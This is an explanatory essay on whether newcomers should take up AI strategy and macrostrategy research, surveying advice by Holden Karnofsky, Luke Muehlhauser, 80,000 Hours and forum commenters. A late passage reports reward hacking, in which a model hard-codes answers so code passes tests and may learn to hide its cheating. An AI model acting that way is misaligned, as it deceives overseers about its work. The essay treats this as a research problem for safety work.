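# Does AI strategy and macrostrategy research suit newcomers?

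## What AI strategy research is and why its questions are hard to begin

AI strategy research is the study of how the development of advanced AI may go and which actions would improve the outcome. A strategy researcher might ask when AI will be able to do most scientific work, whether governments will see that coming, or whether a charitable foundation should want the leading AI companies to move faster or slower. Funders, governments and AI companies can all use the answers. Few people do this work, and they disagree about whether newcomers should start by working on these questions directly or first spend some years in government, at an AI company or in another kind of research. Newcomers here are people with no track record in AI strategy research, whether they are students or experienced people from other fields.

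### Strategy research and its neighbours

AI Safety Fundamentals, a team that publishes courses on AI risk, describes strategy research as the first stage of a longer process. Strategy researchers work out high-level goals, policy developers turn them into detailed proposals, advocates persuade decision makers to adopt the proposals, and others implement them. Strategy researchers also need information from the later stages, because a goal is of little use if no legislature would consider it. Day-to-day policy work happens in those later stages. For example, a civil servant drafting rules on how quickly AI companies must report accidents has already accepted that accident reporting is worth the effort. A strategy researcher asks whether it is worth the effort compared with whatever else the same people could push for.

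Technical alignment research aims instead to create AI systems that reliably do what their designers want, even once the systems are much more capable than the designers. This definition comes from *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) by Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. Most alignment researchers pursue one line of work, guided by their own intuitions about what looks promising. A strategy researcher studies many such lines, without necessarily adding to any of them, to judge how far they are likely to get and where people and money should go.

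The methods vary widely. AI Safety Fundamentals distinguishes eight kinds of work, including tracking the semiconductor supply chain, writing case studies of nuclear weapons governance, forecasting, and fairly abstract philosophy. Job adverts often call all of it "AI governance". Strategy questions can be narrow. For example, a strategy researcher may care how much computation the human brain performs because the answer bears on when AI will match human abilities. Open Philanthropy had a team working on questions of this type, which it called worldview investigations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the team's former leader, Joe Carlsmith (2025), recalls an early summary of the hypotheses they were checking: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

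Macrostrategy research is the broadest part of the field. Its researchers look for neglected issues, rank priorities and ask what a good long-run future would be. *Macrostrategy research*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that this work has no single agreed name. Its examples include how a very rapid burst of AI progress might play out and who should govern resources if civilisation expands into space. In earlier work, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom were searching for neglected problems of enormous scale when they developed the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Such research usually needs several more steps before it could become government policy.

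### Karnofsky's list of questions

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy (Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*). In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic to work on its safety strategy (Fortune, 2025).

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022), then at Open Philanthropy, listed eleven questions whose answers he thought would help people spend money and effort much better. All of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. They fall into three groups.

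The first group of questions is about alignment. How difficult should we expect it to be? What result in alignment research would be worth a billion-dollar prize?

He called the second group AI strategy in a narrower sense. Its questions mix philosophy with judgements about institutions. One is how much better or worse it would be if transformative AI arrived five years later, or in one country before another. Another is what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser call the AI deployment problem. In an appendix to the list, Karnofsky imagined the head of an AI company who is at least 95% confident that three more months of affordable scaling would produce a "virtual scientist" able to automate research. Making sure it is aligned would take at least another year, and nobody knows how close the company's rivals are. Should the company build it anyway? Should it approach its rivals, and if so, what should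 it show them? Should it go to the government, and if so, whom should it approach and what should it ask for? In 2022 Karnofsky knew of no plausible proposal for what such a company should generally do.

The third group concerns "takeoff", the passage from modest AI to world-changing AI. Karnofsky sketched three speeds. In the fastest, a self-improving system that isn't very capable becomes able to take over the world within weeks. In the middle case, it takes five to ten years to get from a world much like today's to one where the economy at least doubles every year. In the slowest, clear and widely accepted signs appear well over a decade before any point of no return. Someone who expects the fastest takeoff should prepare now, by working on alignment and on the habits of the companies likely to lead, while someone who expects the slowest has more reason to spend on improving institutions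 in general. A related question is which early uses of AI, such as persuasion or policing, might upend the world before highly general AI exists.

### A worked example: how hard will alignment be?

Suppose a large foundation is deciding what to do about AI. If it has good arguments that alignment will be very hard and will require what Karnofsky calls "heroic coordination", it should pay people to spread those arguments and to bring companies and governments into agreements. Karnofsky thought persuasion alone could absorb a huge amount of talent and money. If the foundation instead has good arguments that alignment is likely to go fairly smoothly, a large part of the remaining problem is who gets transformative AI first, so the foundation should help the countries and companies most likely to use it wisely to move faster.

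These two programmes work against each other. Helping a favoured developer to speed up intensifies the race and leaves everyone less time for alignment. Campaigning for caution mainly slows the developers who listen, and they may be the ones one would want in front. A foundation that guesses wrong may therefore do harm as well as waste its money, and splitting the budget between the two would not obviously solve the problem. Other answers are also possible. A researcher who concluded that nobody can align systems based on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would have reason to fund other approaches and to argue against investing in deep learning at all. Karnofsky did allow that some actions look good whatever the answer is, so those need not wait for it.

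The question at the top of Karnofsky's list is still open, and two writers' assessments of Anthropic, one of the most important AI companies, depend on the answer. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In November, CA23 (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, called the company's approach deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but granted that it might be optimal if the risk from misaligned AI is negligible.

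Anyone trying to answer this question would first need to make it more precise, because it is vague, as Karnofsky conceded in the appendix. He offered two sharper versions. The first is what share of the value of an excellent future we should expect to lose to misaligned AI. The second is how long developers would have to delay to reduce the chance of catastrophe below some chosen level. The choice between them changes what is worth reading.

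After reading widely in alignment research, Karnofsky would consider several ways to start. He might imagine that current techniques could suddenly produce transformative AI within a few months, and write down the steps he would take: train the system for some helpful task such as safety research, run small contained experiments before the full training, keep adjusting until a specified behaviour appeared, then train more broadly while restricting what the system could do. He would estimate the probability that the plan would end in catastrophe, show it to people who disagreed, and try to learn their reasons. Or he might draft many conditional claims, such as that catastrophe is very likely if developers rely on human feedback plus the best results of five named research programmes, and argue for each in writing until he found one he could defend. He might also try surveys and debates, though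 he would not expect much from them alone.

The question doesn't determine which of these to try first or when the work is finished. The number attached to the plan is an opinion that critics can dispute but no one can check against an outcome in advance. A related question on the list shows how serious this difficulty is. Karnofsky wrote that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe. He also expected no research on the difficulty of alignment to be so definitive that it removed the need for more within the next few years.

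A well-scoped question, by contrast, has a clear goal and a recognisable answer. One example is how a language model's performance changes as the model gets bigger. This may be expensive to investigate, but the researcher knows that training models of several sizes, measuring their performance and plotting the results will answer the question.

### Wicked problems

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined, with no clear goal and no clear way to know when, or whether, one has solved it. His main example comes from charity evaluation, not AI. In 2007, after GiveWell had chosen its top charity, he tried to write a page explaining what the recommendations meant. He first wrote that GiveWell had looked for the single charity that saves the most lives per dollar, but it had not found that charity and he could not pretend it had. He then wrote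 candidly that GiveWell had picked a cause arbitrarily, emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59 and liked one of the 12 finalists best, but it was hard to see why anyone would want to read that.

Karnofsky's third attempt was to say that the recommended charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. This was worth saying if true, but checking it meant going through the websites of the 48 charities that had not replied. He got through six in the first hour and expected the whole list to take a day. Then he found that a charity that builds wells cited academic literature, and after two weeks of reading about wells and iron supplements, he was a third of the way down the list. He reconstructed this from memory long afterwards, so the details are best treated as illustrative. He concluded that he had been posing the question and answering it at the same time, so he could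 never tell whether he was doing useless work or skipping work he needed.

The researcher on alignment difficulty is in the same position, making claims that are either too strong to defend or too weak to matter. GiveWell could at least read what charities had sent in, but strategy researchers often theorise about AI systems that do not exist yet, which, as 80,000 Hours points out, makes it hard to check whether their conclusions are correct.

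It is also hard to predict how long this work will take. Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, recalls that GiveWell meant to publish recommendations for five causes by Thanksgiving 2007. It published the first on 6 December and the last in about May. He blames the delay on having had no idea how much work lay ahead. Academic authors usually inherit a standard for when a piece is good enough from their discipline, but AI strategy researchers have to invent one and decide how strictly to apply it. Karnofsky suggests asking how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is significantly off. He estimated that a smart critic without much background would have needed about ten hours to do this to GiveWell's work by the time its donors began to find the answers satisfying.

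Muehlhauser used the same term, "wicked problem", for AI governance as a whole. After hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, he reported in 2021 that they had very little consensus, perhaps less than a few years before, on which goals were beneficial to pursue or on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. By contrast, Karnofsky said in a later interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that much technical safety work now consists of engineering problems where "you'll know if you solved it".

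Choosing a smaller question helps less than one might hope. In 2021 Karnofsky suggested that people interested in this sort of research could practise by estimating the odds of an existential catastrophe this century or, as a narrower and probably more tractable exercise, the odds of nuclear winter (a long global cooling caused by smoke and dust from a nuclear war). He warned in a footnote that he expected even most investigations of that kind to "balloon". To estimate the odds of nuclear winter, a researcher has to consider how likely nuclear war is, how much material a typical bomb throws into the air, and whether states might use bigger bombs, and how much bigger. The researcher can answer each sub-question roughly and move on, which Karnofsky says is very difficult, or focus on one of them. Focusing on one is more manageable, but a funder can't decide whether to worry about nuclear winter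 from a good estimate of dust per bomb alone.

In 2022 Karnofsky thought small, narrow studies were entirely reasonable, especially for practice, but he leaned towards tackling the large question directly. His model was the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive and covered many parts of the argument only briefly. Other people then wrote narrower reports on the parts it had handled badly. On this view, once someone has produced a rough answer to a wicked problem, that answer can give later researchers well-scoped questions.

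### How many people do this work

In February 2022 Karnofsky estimated that all multi-person organisations combined employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like those on his list. He left out people working on their own, whose situation he found harder to judge. He knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would substantially change readers' minds about how difficult alignment is. AI Safety Fundamentals takes its figure of fewer than 20 from him, so it isn't an independent count.

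80,000 Hours says in its current review, which refers to work from December 2025, that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. It gives no source for that number.

The two figures cover different groups, so comparing them doesn't show that the field has doubled or tripled. Karnofsky counted full-time employees, and his eleven questions include some that few people would call macrostrategy, such as how funders should invest their savings. The 80,000 Hours figure is not limited to employees of organisations, and it includes subjects missing from Karnofsky's list, such as the governance of resources in space. Both figures are guesses by well-placed observers rather than survey results.

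## What Karnofsky advised between 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Karnofsky published a post of career advice for longtermists, people who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He organised it around "aptitudes", clusters of skills that someone can build in many jobs and later apply to many problems. He listed nine: running and supporting organisations, rising through a government, communicating ideas to new audiences, founding organisations, building communities, software engineering, information security, academic work, and research on the questions that matter most to longtermists. AI strategy research falls under the last of these, which also covers questions that have little to do with AI, such as how a foundation should divide its money among grantees.

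Karnofsky offered an alternative to the advice he usually heard in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. That advice started from a target, such as a particular role at a particular kind of organisation. He thought most people guess wrong about where they will be in ten years. In an interview from the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he imagined two project managers. One hopes the job will lead to project management at an effective altruist organisation. The other only wants to find out whether they are good at managing projects, which they can learn from colleagues and promotions. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations don't need project managers, but some job that nobody foresaw, perhaps at an AI company, needs a good manager. He meant this advice especially for people early in their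 careers who don't yet know what they are good at.

Karnofsky declined to rank the aptitudes by impact. He thought that how good someone is at their work probably matters more than which aptitude they choose, and that any ranking would be a wild guess that depended on his current views about which problems matter most. He suggested doing what you will succeed at and trusting your instincts about what to try next. He ended the post by discouraging readers from "taking advice", by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they think a particular person would want.

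### Trying research alone

Karnofsky called research one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at because it demands so much self-direction. He told 80,000 Hours that longtermists did not have a long list of things they were confident people should do, which helps explain why researchers have to direct themselves. He compared this to a young organisation that hires too early, where the new staff want to help but the founders cannot explain how, and struggle to guide anyone who doesn't think as they do.

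He still suggested that people try it on their own. If the work needs self-direction wherever one does it, working alone is a reasonable test. He advised beginners to find out whether the research was enjoyable, interesting or useful, without pushing for a job. They would pick a question, study it deeply enough to form a view from their own reasoning, publish the view and the reasoning, and discuss it with whoever replied. For an easier start, they could criticise a recent forum post, make public forecasts and explain them, check one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, or review the medical literature on a question of personal interest. They did not need to be original, because in Karnofsky's experience writing out a widely accepted story in detail often exposes points of confusion.

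He also listed paid ways to develop the aptitude: a job at a research organisation, a degree in a field such as philosophy, computer science or economics, or work full of difficult judgement calls, as in some parts of finance and politics. He made none of them a condition for trying the research.

Karnofsky gave four milestones for telling whether the attempt is going well:

- The person is managing to put in the time and produce written work. He expected many people to find this the hardest.
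- The person believes they have made several points that are new, valid and reasonably important.
- At least several people whose judgement they respect, and who have thought seriously about the subject, agree.
- The person is making contacts that seem likely to lead to funding or a job.

The milestones rely on the opinions of the researcher and a few informed readers rather than on checking conclusions against real-world evidence. Such opinions may be all that anyone can ask for in work on these questions.

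Karnofsky guessed, very roughly, that someone who is an excellent fit would mostly reach these milestones in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time route totals 104 to 156 working days, compared with about 260 in a full-time year. He set the part-time total lower because he thought ideas develop in the background between working days. He counted from when someone sets time aside and means to use it, even if they then fail to. He also allowed for even excellent researchers often losing focus and working less than they had planned. He gave no figure for people who are merely good at the work.

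### The 2022 test of fit

When Karnofsky published his list of research questions in February 2022, he said more bluntly that the vast majority of people were not a fit for working on them. But he did not think lack of experience was "the main blocker", and he feared that some of the few suitable people were ruling themselves out because they lacked exceptional mathematical ability or had never thought about AI. He asked for creativity, independent thinking, mental flexibility and the ability to reshape a question while working on it.

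Karnofsky thought a highly talented and dedicated generalist with no background in AI, alignment or computer science could, within a year, become one of the 25 people in the world with the broadest knowledge of alignment. He meant knowledge of the many different research agendas and arguments, not expertise in one of them. In a footnote he said he was comparing them with the 25 most knowledgeable people of early 2022, and that he hoped the bar would be quite a bit higher a year later. So the claim partly reflects how small and young the field was. It is also a claim about learning what others have said, which someone could do without making progress on the questions.

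Karnofsky proposed that people find out whether they are suited by working through six stages, with permission to stop at almost any point.

| Stage | What the person does | Time | When it is reasonable to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Picture the work | Reads a detailed version of one question and imagines spending a free day on it | No figure given, presumably an hour or two | They have no idea what steps they would even take |
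| 2. Get up to speed | Reads enough to start thinking and writing, without trying to read most of the literature | No figure given, but possible alongside a job | They dislike the reading, make no headway after several tries, or keep reading without feeling closer to starting |
| 3. Try one day | Works on the question for a free day | At least 2 focused hours, with a couple more days if the first goes badly | They keep falling short |
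| 4. Try four weeks | Gives most of four weeks to the question | At least 60 focused hours | They fall short, or don't feel they are making progress |
| 5. Try several months | Drafts an argument for one useful point, roughly good enough for an online forum | A few months | No stopping rule given |
| 6. Get feedback | Shows the work to others in the field | No figure given | They judge from the response |

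The figure of 60 hours comes from working three hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Karnofsky regarded four focused hours as a pretty good day for someone new to this work and two as a poor one. He would have been just as happy with someone who worked four hours a week for three weeks and then seven hours a day for seven days, a total of 61 hours.

He expected most people to stop during the first three stages. They would have spent at most about three free days, plus reading time, and would not have had to leave their jobs. The fourth stage is much harder to arrange, because few employers give people a month off to think about AI. Karnofsky acknowledged this and asked to hear from people who needed help with it. If the fifth stage lasts three months at the same pace, it adds about 195 focused hours, so the whole test takes at least four months. He also suggested that people might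 try several questions before giving up altogether.

Most of the stopping rules concern motivation. Until the sixth stage, only the researcher judges the work, so a person could put in 60 hours and feel that things were going well while producing nothing of value. The early stages are better at identifying people who can't stand the work than people who are good at it. That may be a sensible order if, as Karnofsky believed, most people fail because they can't sustain the effort.

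Karnofsky preferred large questions to narrow ones partly because of what a person learns from them. A large question raises many side issues, and researchers have to decide which could change the answer and skip the rest. Karnofsky considered this one of the most important skills to practise. Someone who writes a full report on a single historical case gets less of that practice, because choosing a narrow topic already settles what to leave out.

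He also did not think the most original people should spend their time looking for problems that nobody has noticed, which is one of the things macrostrategy researchers do. As far as he could tell, effective altruists had found all their main causes very early. For example, *Astronomical Waste*, an influential argument about the value of the long-run future, dates from 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. He knew of no comparably revolutionary idea from the previous decade, although the people who had produced the earlier ones were still around. He granted that looking for such problems might be the most valuable work, but he guessed that at least some of the questions on his list were worth more.

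Karnofsky was looking for people who could create a worldview of their own but would choose to work on somebody else's question. This combination is unusual because people who can create a worldview usually want to go on promoting it. His example was Nate Soares, who had spent ten years on a plan to reform how governments are structured, then dropped it to support, and later work for, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

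### Clearer jobs elsewhere

In his 2023 post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that he still mostly endorsed his list of questions, though he would write it slightly differently. He now placed work on such questions among "low-guidance" jobs, along with projects that barely existed yet, such as working out safety standards for AI companies. He wrote that these jobs make sense only for people who instantly recognise themselves in the description. He thought people who need very little guidance do this research best, so he was "hesitant to recommend it as a mainline career option".

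Karnofsky came closest to advising people to build skills first in the same post. He thought it was bad to rush into a mediocre fit with any of the jobs he listed, which ranged from security and government to forecasting. It was better, if necessary, to stay out of AI while building skills and waiting for a great fit. How much experience he thought people needed varied by job. He thought people interested in information security could learn from the many practitioners who work outside AI, and might well start in a junior role outside AI themselves. For AI safety research and engineering, he warned against assuming that years of experience were necessary, because he had seen people move over from fields such as physics and succeed extremely quickly.

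By 2024 Karnofsky could point to more openings. His post that year, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, listed jobs with "relatively clear goals" at well-developed organisations, many of them open to people who knew little about AI. The employers included the UK AI Safety Institute, several AI companies, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The post also listed fellowships leading into US policy jobs. He mainly chose organisations with at least ten open roles on the 80,000 Hours job board, and avoided very small or new ones whose goals were still changing. Many of the jobs involved testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or deciding what companies should do when they found them. The post listed no jobs working on the questions from his 2022 list.

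The change was larger still by July 2025, when Karnofsky recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, published that October as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He had written a document called "Examples of well-scoped object-level work for reducing AI risk", and he discussed many of the examples with Wiblin. He recalled that around 2016, people who wanted to help could theorise about alignment or try to persuade others that the problem was real, but they could not tell whether they were achieving anything either way. He said they could now take an ordinary job with a manager and clear feedback.

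His main example was reward hacking, in which an AI model gets credit for a task without doing what the person intended. A model asked to write an app might put correct answers directly into the code, so that the app passes its tests but doesn't really work. One remedy is to tell the model during training that this behaviour is fine, so that training doesn't teach it to break the rules, and then to tell it the opposite when people use it for real work. Karnofsky said that this apparently works to some extent. Researchers can test this remedy by checking whether the model cheats less. The model may only have learned to hide its cheating, but he thought the models of 2025 were unreliable enough at hiding things for researchers to limit that uncertainty.

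Other examples came from security, the welfare of AI systems, and preparation for pandemics. When Wiblin announced the interview, he quoted Karnofsky as saying that there is probably a way to use whatever skills someone has. Karnofsky now advised most people who wanted to work on AI safety to find organisations with plenty of vacancies, look for one they liked, and apply, though he did not promise that everyone would get a job. He also thought that slightly too many people were going into policy, especially US federal policy, and told listeners not to assume that they should be "climbing random ladders in the government".

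In 2022 Karnofsky had asked which well-scoped research would be useful for alignment, and the 2025 examples partly answer that question. But in 2022 he wanted research that addressed the hardest and most important parts of the problem, whereas in 2025 he was content with engineering problems whose solutions would bring "some amount of risk reduction".

By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, was married to its president and co-founder, and had a large financial stake in the company through her. He had disclosed her shares in Anthropic and OpenAI in the 2023 and 2024 posts, both of which pointed readers towards jobs at those companies. In the 2025 interview he told 80,000 Hours that he was not a neutral party, that he knew most about the work closest to him, and that good safety work also went on elsewhere. He also suggested that people who sort employers by number of vacancies should give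 non-profits some extra weight, because companies would otherwise dominate the list. These ties are a reason for caution about his enthusiasm for company jobs, but they matter much less for the 2022 test of fit, which does not direct anyone to an AI company. 80,000 Hours was not wholly independent either, because its largest funder when the 2021 interview came out was Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's employer.

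### Is "build other skills first" a fair summary?

Karnofsky thought that strategy research was important and short of people, and that few people were suited to it. Readers often add that it offers little well-scoped or "shovel-ready" work, so most newcomers should build other skills first. That addition combines remarks from different years about different kinds of work.

Karnofsky's 2022 remark about the scarcity of well-scoped work was about alignment research. He thought very little of it was both relevant to the hardest problems and easy for new researchers to take up. *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, the appendix to the 2022 post, lists the corresponding question under AI alignment. He raised the shortage as something for strategy researchers to fix, which made it a reason for more people to do strategy research. 80,000 Hours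 used "shovel-ready" in its introduction and headings for the 2025 interview to describe safety projects that are available in large numbers. It is still reasonable to infer that strategy research had little well-scoped work, since Karnofsky called most of the questions on his own list vague and open-ended.

The advice to build other skills first has weaker support. In the four posts, Karnofsky never tells most newcomers to do that before they try strategy research. In 2021 he invited people to try research in their free time, and in 2022 he gave them a test they could start without leaving their jobs. In 2023 he hesitated to recommend strategy research as a career, which is different from spending a few days finding out whether one can do it. His advice to build skills outside AI was for people who would otherwise rush into a job that suited them badly.

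Karnofsky expected most newcomers to drop out of the test early, and by 2025 he saw plenty of other useful work for them, so most will probably end up using other aptitudes. But in his account they would try the research first, which for most of them would take some reading and a few free days.

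## The case for experience first and the case for starting directly

Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, gave more cautious advice. In July 2021, seven months before Karnofsky published his list of questions, Muehlhauser recommended that most people who wanted to do strategy research first get experience in government or at a leading AI company. Both men thought the research was important and hard, and they differed mainly over what a newcomer should do first.

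### Experience first

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser recommended that newcomers study many relevant topics, discuss the issues in depth with veterans of the field, and work in the relevant parts of a key government or at a top AI company, ideally both. These jobs would give them "a detailed picture of the opportunities and constraints" that governments and companies face.

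For example, suppose a researcher concludes that an AI company on the verge of automating research should warn the government. The advice is of little use to the company unless the researcher also knows which officials could act on the warning and what the law lets them do. Someone who has worked in a ministry will probably think of these problems at once, but a researcher without that experience may publish the recommendation without noticing the omission.

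Muehlhauser's own experience also supported his view, since he and several others had tried for years to settle which goals were worth pursuing, without clear progress. But some of the research he had found most informative since 2015 came from outside governments and AI companies. His list included OpenAI's studies of how AI systems improve with scale, but also Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI might arrive, a think tank's work on the semiconductor supply chain, and *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. So a job in a key institution can't be strictly necessary, although some of these researchers may have had one earlier in their careers.

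A commenter called weeatquince disputed Muehlhauser's account, saying that almost nobody had tried. The commenter had read some impressive forecasting but seen very few of the basic steps one would expect, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario planning or tabletop exercises. People at several research organisations had also said this work was not happening. Both accounts could be true, since a few people may have thought hard about the goals without using the ordinary methods of policy planning. In that case a newcomer could contribute by applying those methods, but someone who had learned them in a government job would have a head start.

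In February 2022, a commenter called Mauricio quoted Muehlhauser's advice under Karnofsky's list of questions and asked why it differed from Karnofsky's. Mauricio was asking about the questions closest to government, such as how an AI company should behave when close to building transformative AI. Mauricio suggested that perhaps people can test their fit without much experience but would benefit a lot from experience when doing the work itself.

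Karnofsky replied that this was "pretty valid". He thought some experience was important, or at least some exposure, which people could get by talking to insiders. But he expected diminishing returns, and did not think people necessarily needed several years inside key institutions to be helpful.

This reply narrows the disagreement a good deal. A newcomer can arrange a dozen conversations with officials in a few months, and the first few will probably correct the worst misunderstandings. But officials may not be free to describe how a decision was made, and an outsider may not know what to ask. A student may also struggle to get replies, whereas Karnofsky, who ran a large foundation, could talk to almost anyone in the field.

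The next line of Muehlhauser's advice, which Mauricio didn't quote, offers a way round this problem. A newcomer can take a narrow question from someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI and is closer to having the right background. The newcomer doesn't need to understand fully why the answer matters, because the more experienced person has already judged that it would affect what people do. The newcomer can start immediately and has someone to report to, but gets little practice in choosing questions, and an experienced person has to find the time to define one. Muehlhauser said it was difficult to define projects that would clarify the field's goals and that people from outside the field could carry out.

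Another commenter under Karnofsky's list, matthewp, objected to the claim that a talented generalist could acquire one of the world's broadest understandings of alignment within a year. To judge how difficult alignment will be, matthewp argued, a researcher should imagine that misaligned AI has killed everyone, then work backwards to what form the AI took, which of today's systems it descended from, and what changed to make it dangerous. This requires some understanding of capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Matthewp thought that learning it would take much more than a year, and that people without it would arrive with ideas that "lack technical purchase".

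Karnofsky meant breadth of knowledge, so his claim could be true even if matthewp is right about technical depth. The objection matters most for questions such as which experiments would reveal how hard alignment is. A researcher will have trouble answering that question if they can't tell whether an experiment is feasible or what its result would imply about larger models. The objection matters much less for other questions on the list. Karnofsky thought the ideal researcher on AI strategy in the narrower sense would know a lot about AI, but wouldn't need to know as much as someone working on alignment. He thought the questions about takeoff particularly suited people interested in economics. So how long a newcomer should prepare depends partly on which question they choose.

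An older argument for building skills first mostly concerns other jobs. In 2017 the project manager of the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed, wrote that the field was stuck on "disentanglement research", which meant turning a tangle of vague questions into ones that ordinary researchers could answer. Until someone did that, most policy work would have to wait, and even very talented people would find it hard to contribute directly. The project manager advised them to build skills and move into influential positions so that they could act once the direction was clear.

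These people would be preparing to carry out a strategy that others had developed. For the research itself, the only good predictor of success the project manager knew of was past success at this type of research. The ability did not seem to correlate closely with other talents or expertise. The project manager advised people who were unsure whether they had it to find a tangled question and try to make progress on it alone. The author no longer endorses the post, so it is better read as a record of what one well-placed person thought in 2017 than as current advice.

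In its current guide, 80,000 Hours makes a milder case for experience. It suggests that people might try other AI risk research roles, such as AI governance or technical safety, before applying for jobs in macrostrategy research, because they would work on more concrete topics and get better feedback. A macrostrategy researcher can be wrong for years without finding out, while someone in one of these other roles who is often wrong will find out and can learn to be less confident or to check different things.

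It is less clear how well such a job prepares someone to choose and reshape questions. A junior researcher usually works on a question that somebody else has defined. They may become careful and productive without learning how to approach a question as open as how hard alignment will be. If this ability is as separate from other talents as the 2017 writer believed, performance in a governance job is weak evidence of whether someone has it. So even someone who takes one of these jobs has reason to try a strategy question at weekends.

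### Starting directly

Employers do not usually require the experience that Muehlhauser recommended. According to 80,000 Hours, macrostrategy research jobs in academia require a PhD, but those outside it have no essential prerequisites. Employers often care more about applicants' abilities than their qualifications. These abilities include noticing which questions matter, making reasonable judgements about messy ones, writing well and working largely independently. Research on the future of AI also requires a strong understanding of AI. Experience can help applicants demonstrate these abilities, and 80,000 Hours mentions postgraduate study, work at a think tank and a record of published writing, the last of which newcomers can start building on their own.

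As a first test, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 or 20 hours on one research question. It doesn't expect groundbreaking insights, but the newcomer will learn what the thinking is like and may get an interesting blog post from it. At four focused hours a day, this takes between two and a half and five days. That is much shorter than the four-week stage of Karnofsky's own test, or than two years in a government job that someone took only to prepare for research they turn out to dislike.

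The obvious objection is that newcomers can't judge their own work. Many will enjoy those 20 hours and produce something that an informed reader would quickly dismiss. 80,000 Hours recommends asking people in the field for comments, but those people will not always have much to say. One person who hires AI governance researchers complains that junior people usually ask for feedback after less than half an hour's work, on ideas too broad or vague to judge. They tentatively advise spending a couple of hours on a detailed plan and a look at the existing literature before asking. A newcomer who has finished a 20-hour project has done at least that much and has something specific to show.

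A second argument for starting directly is that long preparation matters less in a new field. A commenter called Linch made this argument under Karnofsky's 2021 career advice. Linch's impression, from outside the field, was that fairly junior people did a lot of the most important work in AI safety. Linch also argued that short periods of very intense work had succeeded elsewhere. Some early cryptocurrency traders, for example, had spotted an opportunity that might come once in a decade and rearranged their lives around it. During the pandemic, amateur forecasters had often done better than established experts, though Linch made an exception for the mRNA vaccines and much of the work on testing.

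Karnofsky agreed that people could succeed with much less preparation in a new or neglected area, and he counted the AI safety research of the time as one. But he doubted that the most important opportunities would usually be in such areas. He expected that when the decisive period for AI came, many of them would go to people with senior positions in government or AI companies, people who could run large projects, and people with big audiences. Others would go to people who had worked with large AI models for many years, or had spent years developing a rich understanding of the main risks. He thought generalists who were merely willing to drop everything would miss these opportunities.

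His answer is a good argument for long preparation, but only some of that preparation has to happen outside research. People come to understand the main risks in depth largely by studying them, so a newcomer who wants to be in that group in five years should probably start now. The cryptocurrency example is also less clear than it looked. Another commenter pointed out that some of the successful traders already had outstanding skills in relevant areas. Linch agreed that a background in trading or cryptography helps people see this kind of opportunity coming, but noted that others had done well just by flying to Korea and working around its restrictions on moving money.

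Linch also reported that, among the longtermists they knew, more than 60% of those with doctorates from top universities regretted completing them, as did more than 80% of those with medical degrees. These figures are anecdotal, but Karnofsky also said he was sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone was confident they wanted a career that required one. He had meant raises, promotions and the respect of good colleagues rather than degrees. "Get experience first" is therefore a poor reason to spend five years on a doctorate in an unrelated subject.

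Another reader judged Karnofsky's 2021 post "probably net-negative for my life plans" about six months after reading it. It had led them to think they could carry on roughly as normal while improving a few general skills. They now thought it better to work out what would help the future go well, and then learn the skills for that. They suspected the post's approach was right for many people, because a community in which everyone takes long shots will contain many people whose long shots failed. But they did not want it to hold back people willing to take bigger risks.

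As the comment describes, general advice to build skills carries a real danger, because it is so easy to follow that it may change nothing. A person can spend a decade getting promoted and tell themselves that it is all preparation. But the same reader suspected that they were now investing too little in their long-term skills, so the change was not a clear improvement. Karnofsky's post also encouraged people to try research in their free time, and a reader who did so would have been working toward the goal fairly directly.

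At least one person responded to Karnofsky's 2022 list by starting directly. In March 2022 Evan R. Murphy announced a plan to work on the question of which well-scoped research would be useful for alignment. Murphy narrowed the question to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and accepted that this would not show whether other research was better. Eight weeks later Murphy had published two posts, one of which analyzed seven scenarios in which interpretability might help to solve alignment. This is roughly what Karnofsky had hoped people would manage within a few months. Few others seem to have followed. By August 2022 another commenter, calebp, who was considering grants for people who wanted to try such research, had met many people who supported others trying it but not many who had put in substantial effort themselves.

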